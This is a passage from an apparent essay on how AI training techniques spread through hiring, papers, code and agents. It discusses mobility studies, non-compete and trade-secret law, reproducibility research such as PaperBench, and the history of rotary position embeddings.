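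*Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003), a companion paper by the same authors, covers engineers who moved from the United States to South Korea or Taiwan. The authors found 78 candidates by matching names and kept the 28 whose careers they could follow with confidence. After moving, these engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations. The authors paired each cited patent with a control, an uncited patent in the same technical class with nearly the same date. They then compared how often the cited patents and the controls belonged to the engineer's former employer.

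The test statistic is

t = (P₁ − P₂) / √[(P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂))/n]

where P₁ is the share of cited patents that belong to the old employer, P₂ is the same share among the controls, and n is the number of citations. With invented shares of 10% and 5% and 572 citations, t would be about 3.2, well above the usual threshold of 2. The real result was also statistically significant, so the engineers did go on using their former employers' technology. They also cited other companies in their old region somewhat more than expected, but that difference could have been due to chance. The formula treats the 572 citations as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from only 28 people with their own habits.

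Samsung's history better illustrates the value of such people. When the company entered the memory-chip business in 1983, it licensed a design from the American firm Micron, which was reluctant to share important know-how. Samsung set up a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired engineers from companies including IBM and Intel, many of them ethnic Koreans. American and Japanese competitors had predicted that Samsung would need more than three years to produce a 64K chip, but the laboratory mastered the design and production process in six months. Ten months later it had its own design for a 256K chip, which was rated better than Micron's. Korean companies paid some recruits three or four times what they paid their own chief executives.

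By 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked abroad. That share fell as the company trained more of its own engineers. Heavy research spending also contributed to Samsung's success, as did technical help from equipment makers, who wanted to show that their newest machines worked. Still, with a group of experienced recruits and a licence that provided little know-how, Samsung beat the forecasts by years.

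### How much the new employer learns

The 28 engineers' citations came from their own later patents, so they show that the engineers kept using what they knew. But a company has learned much less if nobody else there can use that knowledge. Singh and Agrawal tried to distinguish new hires' continued use of their own knowledge from its use by their colleagues.

They started with American patents from 1981 to 1990 that had a single inventor, and found 3,976 whose inventor later moved to another company. They paired each with a control patent from the same year and technical class, whose inventor had stayed put. Then they counted how often the company that hired the mover cited each patent, before and after the move. The averages, in citations per patent per year, were:

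| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

The numbers are tiny because any one company rarely cites any one patent. The first column shows that the hiring companies were already citing their future recruits' patents almost three times as often as the controls, presumably because companies recruit people whose work interests them. Another study, *Markets for Inventors*, found that the quality of IBM inventors' work affected their chances of leaving for another company. Comparing only the citations after the move would wrongly credit hiring with some of the effect of the companies' earlier interest.

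Singh and Agrawal therefore compared the changes, a method called difference-in-differences. Subtracting the controls' change from the recruits' gives 0.0246. After adjusting for fixed differences between patents and for their age, the estimate was 0.0283 extra citations a year, a rise of 202% over the recruits' original rate. The journal version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), reports a 219% rise. In absolute terms, a company would have to hire the inventor of about 35 patents to gain one extra citation a year.

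To see who was responsible for the increase, Singh and Agrawal used a smaller set of 2,543 more closely matched pairs:

- The recruit's own later patents accounted for 46%.
- Patents by people who had previously worked with her, but without her on the team, accounted for 22%.
- Everyone else in the company accounted for 32%.

The middle group can include new colleagues who learned from the recruit on an earlier project, so the 32% may understate how much the company's own staff learned. Even so, close to half of the effect came from the recruit continuing to build on her own ideas. Singh and Agrawal expected her share to fall quickly as colleagues caught up, but eight years after the move she still accounted for more than a third of the company's citations to her old patents.

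The recruit therefore has a strong bargaining position, since much of what she brought would leave with her. This may help explain the pay Meta offered AI researchers in 2025. It also means a laboratory could start using a technique soon after hiring someone who knows it, yet lose much of its ability to improve that technique if she leaves a year later.

Matching cannot rule out the possibility that a company hired an expert and started using her inventions because it had already decided to enter her field. In that case, it might have used the inventions without hiring her. Singh and Agrawal acknowledge this and prefer to write that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas. Their results also apply only to people whom companies chose to hire, and the next candidate might have transferred less knowledge.

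### Elite life scientists who relocate

Azoulay and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying scientists whose careers they could reconstruct from CVs and other biographical records. Of 9,483 leading life scientists in the United States, 2,894 moved between academic institutions at least 50 miles apart between 1975 and 2004. The study covered only papers and patents from before each move, because the move could not have changed their quality. The researchers matched each paper with a similarly cited one from the same journal and year by a scientist who had stayed.

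They then counted citations from within 25 miles of the old and new institutions, excluding self-citations. The table shows the change after a move, in citations per paper or patent per year, relative to the matched control.

| Type of citation | Old location | New location |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing papers | +0.026 (could be chance) | +0.069 |
| Patents citing papers | −0.026 | +0.007 (could be chance) |
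| Patents citing patents | −0.121 | +0.041 |

After a scientist moved, researchers near the new institution cited the scientist's earlier papers more, while those near the old institution kept citing them. By the end of the period, movers' papers had more than twice as many citations at the destination as the papers of scientists who stayed put had in a randomly chosen comparison city. The movers' papers had been available in the new city before the move, so open publication had not removed the benefit of having the author nearby.

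Patents, most of which came from companies, followed a different pattern. After a scientist left, inventors near her old institution cited her patents less, and the decline was still growing ten years later. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that companies may need to talk to a scientist to turn her work into products. If so, companies can lose access to an idea even though the patent is public.

The timing is also consistent with other explanations. Citations of the scientist's papers at the destination began to rise two years before the move, so her future colleagues' interest may have led to the job offer. Patent citations at the old location began to fall almost four years before the move, although the early decline was small and uncertain. Perhaps local companies had lost interest in her field, and she left partly for that reason.

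The effect at the destination was larger for papers published after 1995, when the internet was becoming common in universities, than for older papers (0.164 citations a year compared with 0.046). This is some evidence against the idea that online papers and code make people less important, though Azoulay and colleagues warn that other changes over the same period could be responsible. Their data also end in 2006, before researchers routinely shared working code.

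Knowledge can also travel back to the former employer. Azoulay and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale of inventors who had moved. An inventor's old location supplied 50% more of the citations to her new patents than it would have if she had never lived there. Her former colleagues apparently kept up with her work. A laboratory that loses a researcher to a competitor may therefore learn more about that competitor's work, at least if she is free to talk about it.

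### Measuring the same thing in AI

These methods are hard to apply to AI laboratories. A laboratory has no reason to patent a successful learning rate or a list of failed fixes, and a patent would make them public. Patent citation counts would also miss techniques that spread through papers and open-source code, as Muon did.

Recent studies of AI workers rely on employment records, which don't show whether a technique moved with a worker to a new employer. A study of AI modeled on Singh and Agrawal's would list the techniques each recruit had worked on, then check how often the new employer's models used them before and after the move. It would make the same comparison for similar techniques whose inventors had stayed where they were. Researchers could try this with open-weight models, but they would need the companies' help to study the leading closed ones.

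For now, the best estimates come from studies of chips, other patented inventions and biology. I expect the effect in AI to have the same direction, but it could be larger or smaller. AI researchers can share code within a company on their first day, which should help colleagues learn faster than they did in the 1980s. But they also change jobs more quickly, which gives colleagues less time to learn from them.

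### Non-compete agreements and Silicon Valley

Employers have long tried to stop rivals from gaining knowledge through hiring. When Hyundai recruited two important engineers from Samsung, Samsung's chairman complained to the president of South Korea, who made both go back. According to Song and colleagues, some junior engineers who had worked on Samsung's most advanced chips moved to Hyundai and LG anyway, and led the spread of the technology within Korea.

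The usual way to restrict hiring is a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for a set time after leaving. It is broader than a confidentiality agreement, which lets her take the job but forbids her to reveal secrets. A non-compete also stops her from using her general skills at a competitor, and the former employer doesn't have to prove that she disclosed anything.

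California law has voided most non-competes since 1872. It covers almost any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions for cases such as the sale of a company. Since 2024, it has also voided non-competes signed outside the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all headquartered in California, so most of the moves described in the previous section took place under this rule.

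The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's rule against non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so engineers there found it harder to join or start a competitor. AnnaLee Saxenian had earlier described Silicon Valley's culture of frequent job changes, which Gilson thought the law had produced. In a passage that Singh and Agrawal quote, Saxenian reports that annual turnover at local electronics companies exceeded 35% in the 1970s and reached 59% at small ones.

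Gilson argues that each company gains by keeping its own engineers and hiring everyone else's, but if all of them use non-competes, knowledge stops circulating and the whole district suffers. No company wants to be the first to give them up. California's law solved this problem by making non-competes unenforceable for all of them.

Comparing Boston with Silicon Valley can't prove this, because the two regions differed in many ways besides their law. Michigan provided a better test. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider antitrust reform. Employers could then enforce agreements that had previously been unenforceable.

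In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to track inventors before and after Michigan began enforcing non-competes. Inventors' mobility fell by about 8% relative to states that continued not to enforce them. It fell further among inventors with skills specific to their employer and among those who specialised in a narrow field. Many AI researchers are narrow specialists, so the average across all inventors may understate the effect on them. The study measured how often inventors changed employers, but not how much the drop in mobility reduced what employers learned from new hires.

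Restrictions may also have benefits, because a company that expects to keep its engineers has more reason to train them and to pay for research they could otherwise take to a rival. Singh and Agrawal give this as a reason not to read their results as a case against non-competes. Evan Starr found some support for it in *Consider This* (2019), which compares American states. An average level of enforcement, compared with none, was associated with 14% more training, most of it paid for by employers. It was also associated with 4% lower hourly wages, so workers seem to have paid for part of the benefit.

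However, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied changes in state law and found that a typical increase in enforceability led to 16% to 19% fewer citation-weighted patents over the next ten years. Companies may well have invested more in their staff, but the gain was too small to offset the loss. Patents are again an imperfect measure, since a company that can keep its engineers may also prefer to keep its inventions secret.

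### American and British rules

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning nearly all non-competes, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge particular agreements instead. The rules on non-competes therefore still vary by state.

British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information. In 2023 the government proposed a limit of three months but did not pass a law. A new government published options in November 2025, including a limit on length and a complete ban, and took comments until February 2026. The courts' test still applied when the consultation closed.

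Non-competes in Britain matter for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that DeepMind had non-competes of six months for some staff in Britain and up to a year for others, who would be paid while they waited. Google replied that it used such clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. A court might not enforce a full year against a particular researcher, even if the contract specifies it.

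The field moves fast enough that Muon reached a trillion-parameter model in nine months, so many of the settings a researcher remembered would be out of date after a year's wait. The wait might protect DeepMind's secrets quite well while depriving the field of a year of her work.

DeepMind's researchers in California can join a competitor as soon as they leave. If the California and London offices do similar work, comparing their researchers would test the effects of non-competes in AI better than any evidence from Michigan.

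### Trade-secret suits

Even without non-competes, a Californian laboratory can sue over trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others don't have it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Courts in some states will stop a person from taking a job on the ground that she could not avoid using her old employer's secrets there. California's courts have rejected that argument, so an employer needs evidence that someone took, disclosed or used a secret.

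When a researcher takes knowledge to a new employer, copied files are the easiest evidence to find. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In early September a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the situation while a case proceeds and doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

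Later that month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint, with permission to file a revised one, because xAI had described the conduct of its former employees but had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI. A laboratory does not become liable merely by hiring someone who has taken files, because the former employer also has to connect the laboratory to the secrets.

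In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while working with companies in China.

None of these cases depended on what a researcher merely remembered. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962, in a passage that Singh and Agrawal quote, that property rights can be only a partial barrier to the spread of information through job changes, because it is hard to define an item of information and distinguish it from similar ones. An engineer who steers her new colleagues away from a failed experiment leaves no file as evidence. Lawsuits probably do more to stop people from taking code and documents than to stop them from using their judgement.

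### China's reported travel limits

Governments can also restrict researchers' movements. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information or the American government might detain them. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company or its parent held their passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources.

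Such limits would affect more than job changes, because a researcher who cannot travel also misses the kind of visits and conversations that Collins's laser builders relied on, though she can still read papers and download code. DeepSeek has done well with a mostly home-grown staff, so the immediate harm to it may be small. The limits could do more harm to foreign laboratories, which would find it harder to recruit DeepSeek's researchers or ask them what had gone wrong in their work.

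## How far can a laboratory get from a paper alone?

A laboratory that cannot hire a technique's inventors or ask them questions may have only their paper to work from. Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, kept notes for years on the papers he tried to implement, many of them for a machine learning library he was writing. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he reviewed 255 attempts in which he had written the code himself and found that he had succeeded with 162 of the papers, or 63.5%.

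### Raff's 255 attempts

The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed a new method. Raff excluded any paper whose published code he had seen before his own version worked. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway on speed. He would accept a 300-fold speed-up where the paper reported a 700-fold one, because such figures depend heavily on the quality of the programming.

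He recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were related to success. These are some of the larger differences:

| Feature of the paper | Attempted | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Raff needed one reading to implement it | 45 | 100% |
| He needed two or three readings | 78 | 90% |
| He needed four or five | 57 | 58% |
| He needed six or more | 75 | 19% |
| Authors gave their settings, or how they chose them | 192 | 72% |
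| Authors did not | 55 | 38% |
| Mainly theoretical | 84 | 37% |
| Mainly empirical | 80 | 83% |
| Needed a GPU | 29 | 83% |
| Needed a cluster of computers | 10 | 0% |

The number of readings had the strongest relationship with success, but it is partly a result of failure, because someone who can't get a method to work will go back to the paper. Whether a paper gives its settings is a fairer test, since Raff could check that without implementing anything.

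Pseudocode, a simplified outline of a program, helped only if it was detailed. Raff reproduced 14 of the 17 papers whose pseudocode was almost as complete as real code. He reproduced 23 of the 57 that gave a terse list of steps, a lower rate than for papers with no pseudocode (58 of 79).

The row for clusters matters most to a laboratory that trains large models. Raff had access to a cluster but never reproduced a paper that required one. He suspected that authors left out details of how they had connected the machines and scheduled the work, or that the software for clusters was still immature. Ten papers are too few to settle this, and Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed have since made work on clusters easier.

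Raff also wrote to the authors about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. His emails often asked about missing or unclear details, so these papers were probably harder than average to reproduce. He reproduced 139 of the other 205, or 68%, without contacting the authors. A short correspondence may therefore have helped him reproduce many papers that he could not have reproduced from the text alone.

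The replies may not account for the whole difference, because authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers, and Raff acknowledged that a reply might have motivated him to keep trying. Still, the result resembles Collins's finding that laser builders needed contact with someone who had made the device work. Some of what Raff's correspondents told him was presumably a setting or step they had forgotten to include in the paper, rather than tacit knowledge.

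The study's main weakness is that Raff made every attempt himself. He chose papers that interested him, including well-known methods for which he could also consult lecture notes. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning and none of the six on Bayesian methods, which could reflect his own background more than the quality of the papers. A well-staffed laboratory would probably do better, but it would be less willing to wait as long as Raff, who took four and a half years of intermittent work to reproduce one paper.

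### Transformer changes that failed to help elsewhere

Even a faithful reimplementation may be useless to a laboratory if the technique doesn't improve its own models. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested this at Google in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*. They implemented dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and compared each with an ordinary Transformer of 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings the same, except for a couple of variants that needed a different optimizer. They measured each model's error on unseen text and its performance on tasks such as summarisation and translation.

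Most of the changes made little difference or did harm. Most of those that helped were small, made the model bigger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase.

SwiGLU is a good example of a small change. An ordinary feed-forward block begins by computing f(XA), where X is a token's vector and f is the nonlinear function. SwiGLU adds another matrix, C, and computes

f(XA) ⊙ XC

where ⊙ multiplies the two results number by number. Narang and colleagues shrank the matrices to keep the total number of parameters the same. The model's error fell from 1.838 to 1.789 with no loss of speed. An engineer can implement SwiGLU correctly from that one line, and it is now part of the standard design of open models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

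One explanation for the many failures is that the original gains were real but depended on the inventors' own software. A codebase contains hundreds of small choices, such as how to set the initial weights, and an inventor who never varied them would have no reason to mention them. The success of methods from Google's own codebase fits this explanation. Narang and colleagues found it plausible that changes to the Transformer often fail to transfer between implementations. They had tried to rule out their own mistakes by writing to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the new code was correct.

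The other possible explanation is that many of the original claims were weak. Inventors have a reason to tune a new method more carefully than the baseline, and some report a single lucky run. The Muon variant, for example, lost most of its advantage once the standard version had equal tuning. Google's researchers tried 25 other configurations of one technique, the Universal Transformer, to check whether fixed settings had been unfair to it. The best configuration cut its error from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the 2.182 that the ordinary Transformer had reached after the same amount of training.

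The pattern in Google's codebase is also weaker evidence for the first reading than it seems. Two of the successful methods developed there were mixtures of experts, which had roughly three to five times as many parameters as the baseline. Laboratories have since used mixtures of experts in many other codebases, so these methods did not depend on Google's software.

If a technique depends on details the paper leaves out, shared code or an experienced recruit can supply them, but neither can help if the reported gain was never real. In that case, a laboratory loses no time by ignoring the paper, and counting published techniques that nobody adopted would greatly exaggerate how slowly useful ideas spread.

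### A repeat with newer techniques

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 different modifications, most of them more recent. They used models with 1.2 billion parameters and judged them by average score on 12 tests. They trained the ordinary model three times from different random starting points to see how much its score varied by chance. The standard deviation was 0.21 percentage points, so a gain of less than about half a point could easily be luck.

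Testing many techniques also creates false successes. If 19 useless modifications each have a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

if the tests are independent. After correcting for this, the researchers found that only two modifications clearly helped. One of these, HybridNorm, then failed in a 3-billion-parameter model. They tried it from three random starting points, and each time training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

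A model's error on unseen text was sometimes a poor guide to how useful the model was. Replacing the usual normalisation in attention with a simpler function raised the error by only 2.4%, but lowered the average test score by 16 points. A laboratory that looked only at the error could have adopted a change that made its model much worse.

Some failures are hard to assign to either reading. Hyper-connections, which give a model several parallel paths between its layers, lowered the score by 2 points, but Zhao and colleagues tested an incomplete version because the shared codebase could not accommodate one part of the original design. Attention residuals lowered the score by 6 points, yet Moonshot uses them in Kimi K3 and Thinking Machines uses them in Inkling 2 Small. Attention residuals may help only in much larger models, or they may require changes to settings that the study held fixed.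 A laboratory that tested the published idea on a small model would probably have rejected it.

Some results were encouraging. Seven promising modifications completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the ordinary model. But the researchers compared them with a single run of that model, so an unusually poor run could have made all seven look better than they were.

### Does access to materials and code increase later use?

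If papers often leave out something important, access to the original materials should help other researchers build on a finding. The strongest test of this comes from biological resource centres, which store cells, microbes and other materials and send them to scientists who request them.

Articles whose materials are held in a centre might receive more citations simply because centres collect materials from important discoveries. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) separated this from the effect of the centre itself by studying collections that moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. They compared use of the associated findings before and after the move, much as Singh and Agrawal did with recruits' patents. They found that an effective centre increased the amount of later research that built on a discovery.

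These centres also certify their materials, so biologists can trust that a sample is correctly labelled, and some of the benefit may come from that trust. A well-tested library such as Hugging Face's Transformers resembles such a centre more than a researcher's own code does, because the library's maintainers review contributions before accepting them.

In machine learning, papers with code receive more citations. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and Tao, 2023) found that the most cited 1% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference, consistently came with code. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) examined papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that those with official code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as those without.

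Hicsonmez and colleagues describe their result as a correlation, so it doesn't show that releasing code would double a paper's citations. Researchers with a strong result have more reason to clean up their code and publish it, because they expect people to use it and are less afraid of what others may find. Large, well-known groups attract citations anyway and can also afford engineers to prepare a release. Researchers in some popular fields also tend to share code. Citations can also come before the code, when readers of a widely cited paper keep asking for it until the researchers publish it.

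Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, estimated how quickly the papers he had earlier tried to implement gained citations. Papers with code gained them faster, and so did papers he had been able to reproduce. His earlier study also provides a rough check on whether better papers come with code. Without looking at the authors' code, he had reproduced 68% of the papers that had it and 59% of those that did not. That difference could be due to chance, so he found no clear sign that authors who share code write more reproducible papers. Their papers could still be better in other ways, such as containing more useful ideas.

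Public data may matter too. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) covers 500 papers from a medical-imaging conference, 36 of which came with code. Papers that used public data received 60.8% more citations a year than papers that used only private data, with a wide 95% interval of 28% to 110%. The study makes no causal claim.

Citations are a poor measure of adoption. Researchers may cite a paper because its released code makes it easy to compare with their own method, and never use the technique again. Hicsonmez and colleagues also counted how often new code acknowledged earlier repositories, which is a better measure of actual use. The most popular 20% of the acknowledged repositories received 81.5% of the acknowledgements, so a small share of released code accounts for most of the reuse.

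A machine learning version of Furman and Stern's study could look at techniques that a popular library added for an accidental reason, such as a volunteer having free time. Researchers could compare how often new models used those techniques before and after the library added them, using as controls similar techniques that it had not added.

### PaperBench and AI agents

AI agents that write and run code could do the work that took Raff years. To test this ability, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built *PaperBench* from 20 papers presented in 2024 at ICML, another leading conference. They gave each agent a paper and asked it to write a program that would reproduce the results. The agent could search the web but not look at the authors' code. The researchers then ran the program on a fresh computer and used another language model to grade the outcome.

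The grading followed a checklist that OpenAI had written with one of each paper's authors. The 20 checklists contained 8,316 requirements in total. Some concerned whether the code was correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results matched. Each requirement had a weight. If one half of a checklist had weight 3 and the other weight 1, an agent that met 40% of the first and 80% of the second would score

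(3 × 40% + 1 × 80%) / 4 = 50%

The best agent in the main test, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, but this rose to 24.4% when the researchers changed its instructions and stopped it from finishing early. Most of the models tended to stop too soon, either treating the work as finished or treating a problem as unsolvable.

Human experts did better but were also far from a full replication. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. At first o1 was ahead because it wrote code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour.

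The agents and human experts in PaperBench received clarifications from the original authors, much like the replies Raff got by email, so the benchmark doesn't quite test what anyone can do with a paper alone. A reader without those clarifications would probably score lower. Nobody should expect a score of 100%, though. The PaperBench researchers noted that even the original authors' published code was often incomplete or faulty.

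### Newer agents and harder tests

These scores come from early 2025, and the models are now very old. Newer tests use different tasks and grading, so they don't measure how much agents have improved on PaperBench.

Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) introduces 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. In each task, an agent must recreate a figure from a paper without seeing the figure, using limited time and computing power. Inherent trained a 27-billion-parameter model called Faraday on such tasks, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the accompanying paper, Hughes (2026) observes that replicating a paper usually exposes details that its authors did not specify, so the agent has to form hypotheses and test them. Faraday's results suggest that a fairly small model can learn to do this.

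Other results depend heavily on what counts as success. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), all twelve runs finished with the evidence that the workflow's own checks required. But on PaperBenchX, a test with 93 tasks from scientific papers, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully replicated only 13 (13.98%), according to *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. PaperBench, by contrast, gives credit for partial success. The article also warns that a number can match the published one by accident, for instance when a simulation has not run long enough to settle.

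Agents can do well at writing a missing part of a program when they have the surrounding code. Researchers at Berkeley deleted the main contribution from the published code of 48 computer science papers, then asked agents to write replacements that outperformed the originals, within five hours and without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). The models might have seen some of the original code in training, but they had to do more than remember it to beat it. A laboratory with a good codebase of its own may therefore have less need of the inventors' code.

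Agents therefore probably make papers more useful, mainly by shortening the implementation stage of the adoption lag. They also make it easier to try a technique that may not work. An engineer with time to implement five papers has to guess which five are worth it, but with agents she might test fifty in small models and discard most of them. Since most published changes to the Transformer seem to offer little, testing many papers could matter more than replicating any one perfectly.

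Missing settings are a harder problem in large models. Suppose a paper omits three settings and each has four plausible values. An agent can easily try all 64 combinations if each run takes an hour on one GPU, but no laboratory would train a trillion-parameter model 64 times. The laboratory has to guess from smaller runs, and HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters shows that such guesses can be wrong. An agent also has very little to work from if a paper describes a laboratory's results but not its method.

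### What the leading laboratories stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the learning rates that EleutherAI later relied on. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, however, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. It did disclose that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Rivals could learn that such predictions were possible, but they had to work out the method themselves.

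Google DeepMind reportedly delays publication of some papers by six months. This is a milder restriction because the papers eventually come out, but six months is a long time in this field.

Hicsonmez and colleagues dismiss companies' competitive reasons for withholding code. They argue that if a paper is detailed enough for others to reimplement the method, the company gains only a little time, and if it isn't, the paper has little scientific value. This is a reasonable complaint about science, but a leading laboratory may want even a little time, because a few months' delay for its competitors could last until it releases its next model.

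Laboratories now restrict more than papers. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London have objected to legally binding limits on what they can say in public. Their complaint concerns public debate about AI, not training methods. According to a Reuters investigation described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought considerable control over what outside evaluators of their models may publish, because they worry about trade secrets.

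John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues searched all 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of more than $1 billion for papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none, according to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper. OpenAI's papers received almost 40% of all the citations in the study, yet only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

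These figures understate what the companies disclose, because the study left out blog posts and technical reports. Jordan's group announced Muon on a web page, and most open-weight developers describe their models in reports on their own sites or in online archives. Many of the 317 companies sell products built with AI and may have no new training techniques to describe. Publication is unattractive even for those that do, according to Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, who is quoted in the article. A drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but an AI company often gains little by disclosing an advance. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but another researcher in the article says nobody paid Google for it.

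Code sharing has recently declined at academic conferences too. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of papers with code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major conferences in machine learning, robotics and control. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, and had been falling at two of them since 2023. About 40% to 50% of papers now come with code, depending on the conference. The decline may have several causes, and the study doesn't show how much company secrecy contributed.

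### Technical reports from open-weight developers

Some developers of open-weight models publish far more than OpenAI did for GPT-4. Moonshot, for example, published its fixes for Muon along with the failures that prompted them. DeepSeek has published detailed reports on its models, and Upstage described its disappointing experience with several training libraries.

Such reports contain several of the things Raff found useful, including settings and practical detail, and they describe methods that have already worked at large scale. That makes them more valuable to a laboratory than a typical conference paper that tests a method on a small model. They still have gaps, particularly about data.

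These developers have reasons to be open. A company that is trying to catch up has fewer secrets worth protecting, and a good report can attract users and recruits. Their openness also benefits laboratories that publish little. OpenAI's engineers can read about Moonshot's fixes for Muon on the day they come out, without having to publish their own.

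## Which channel carried particular techniques?

Most technical reports list the techniques behind a model without explaining how its developers learned of them. Dates can narrow down the possibilities, because each channel tends to leave a different pattern:

- If papers matter most, other groups write their own versions before anyone shares code.
- If code matters most, use rises after a public release or after a large library adds the technique.
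- If people matter most, use follows the inventors to their new employers, even when nobody has published the technique.
- If released weights matter most, other developers continue training those weights, or build new models that share their dimensions and file formats.
- If model outputs matter most, a new model gains a skill although its developers never used the original method.

This test works only on models whose developers disclose the technique, which rules out most of the leading closed models. Developers usually settle a model's design before training starts, so code that came out a month before the model's release probably came too late to influence it. Inventors often publish a paper and code together, and then only smaller clues can show which one developers used, such as an acknowledgement, a copied setting or the order in which a program stores its numbers. A library may add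 a technique because users are already asking for it, so a later rise in use doesn't prove that the library caused it.

### Rotary position embeddings

Attention compares tokens without regard to their order, so a model needs some other way to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Early Transformers added a vector for each position to the token's own vector. In March 2021, Su Jianlin described a different method, which he called rotary position embedding, or RoPE, in *Transformer Upgrade Path* (苏剑林, 2021), a post on his Chinese-language blog.

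Su wanted the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n to depend only on q, k and the distance m − n. He treated each pair of numbers in a vector as a point on a plane and showed that rotating the point meets this requirement if the angle grows by the same amount θ at each position. For example, if θ is 10° and the query and key both start as [1 0], they turn by 50° and 30° at positions 5 and 3, and their score is cos 20°, or about 0.94. At positions 105 and 103 they turn much further, but the angle between them is still 20°, so the score is the same.

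A real query has many such pairs, which turn at different speeds. For a vector of length d, pair i turns at each position by

θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d) radians

With d = 64, the first pair turns by 57° per token, while the last takes about 47,000 tokens to make a full turn. Su took these speeds from the original Transformer. He also tried training them, but they hardly changed, so he left them fixed.

Su published code and a trained Chinese model with the post. Researchers at EleutherAI read his blog, and in April they published an explanation in English because interest had so far been mostly in Chinese circles. Su's code used a different framework, so they wrote versions for PyTorch and Google's JAX. They also tested rotary embeddings in models with about 1.4 billion parameters and measured an error of 2.173, compared with 2.240 for learned positions and 2.223 for the method in Google's T5. The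 extra computation slowed training by only 1% to 3%.

EleutherAI released GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with rotary embeddings, on 9 June 2021, according to noze's *GPT-NeoX and GPT-J*. That was 11 weeks after Su's post. For GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues followed GPT-J in rotating only the first quarter of each vector, a choice supported by their early experiments.

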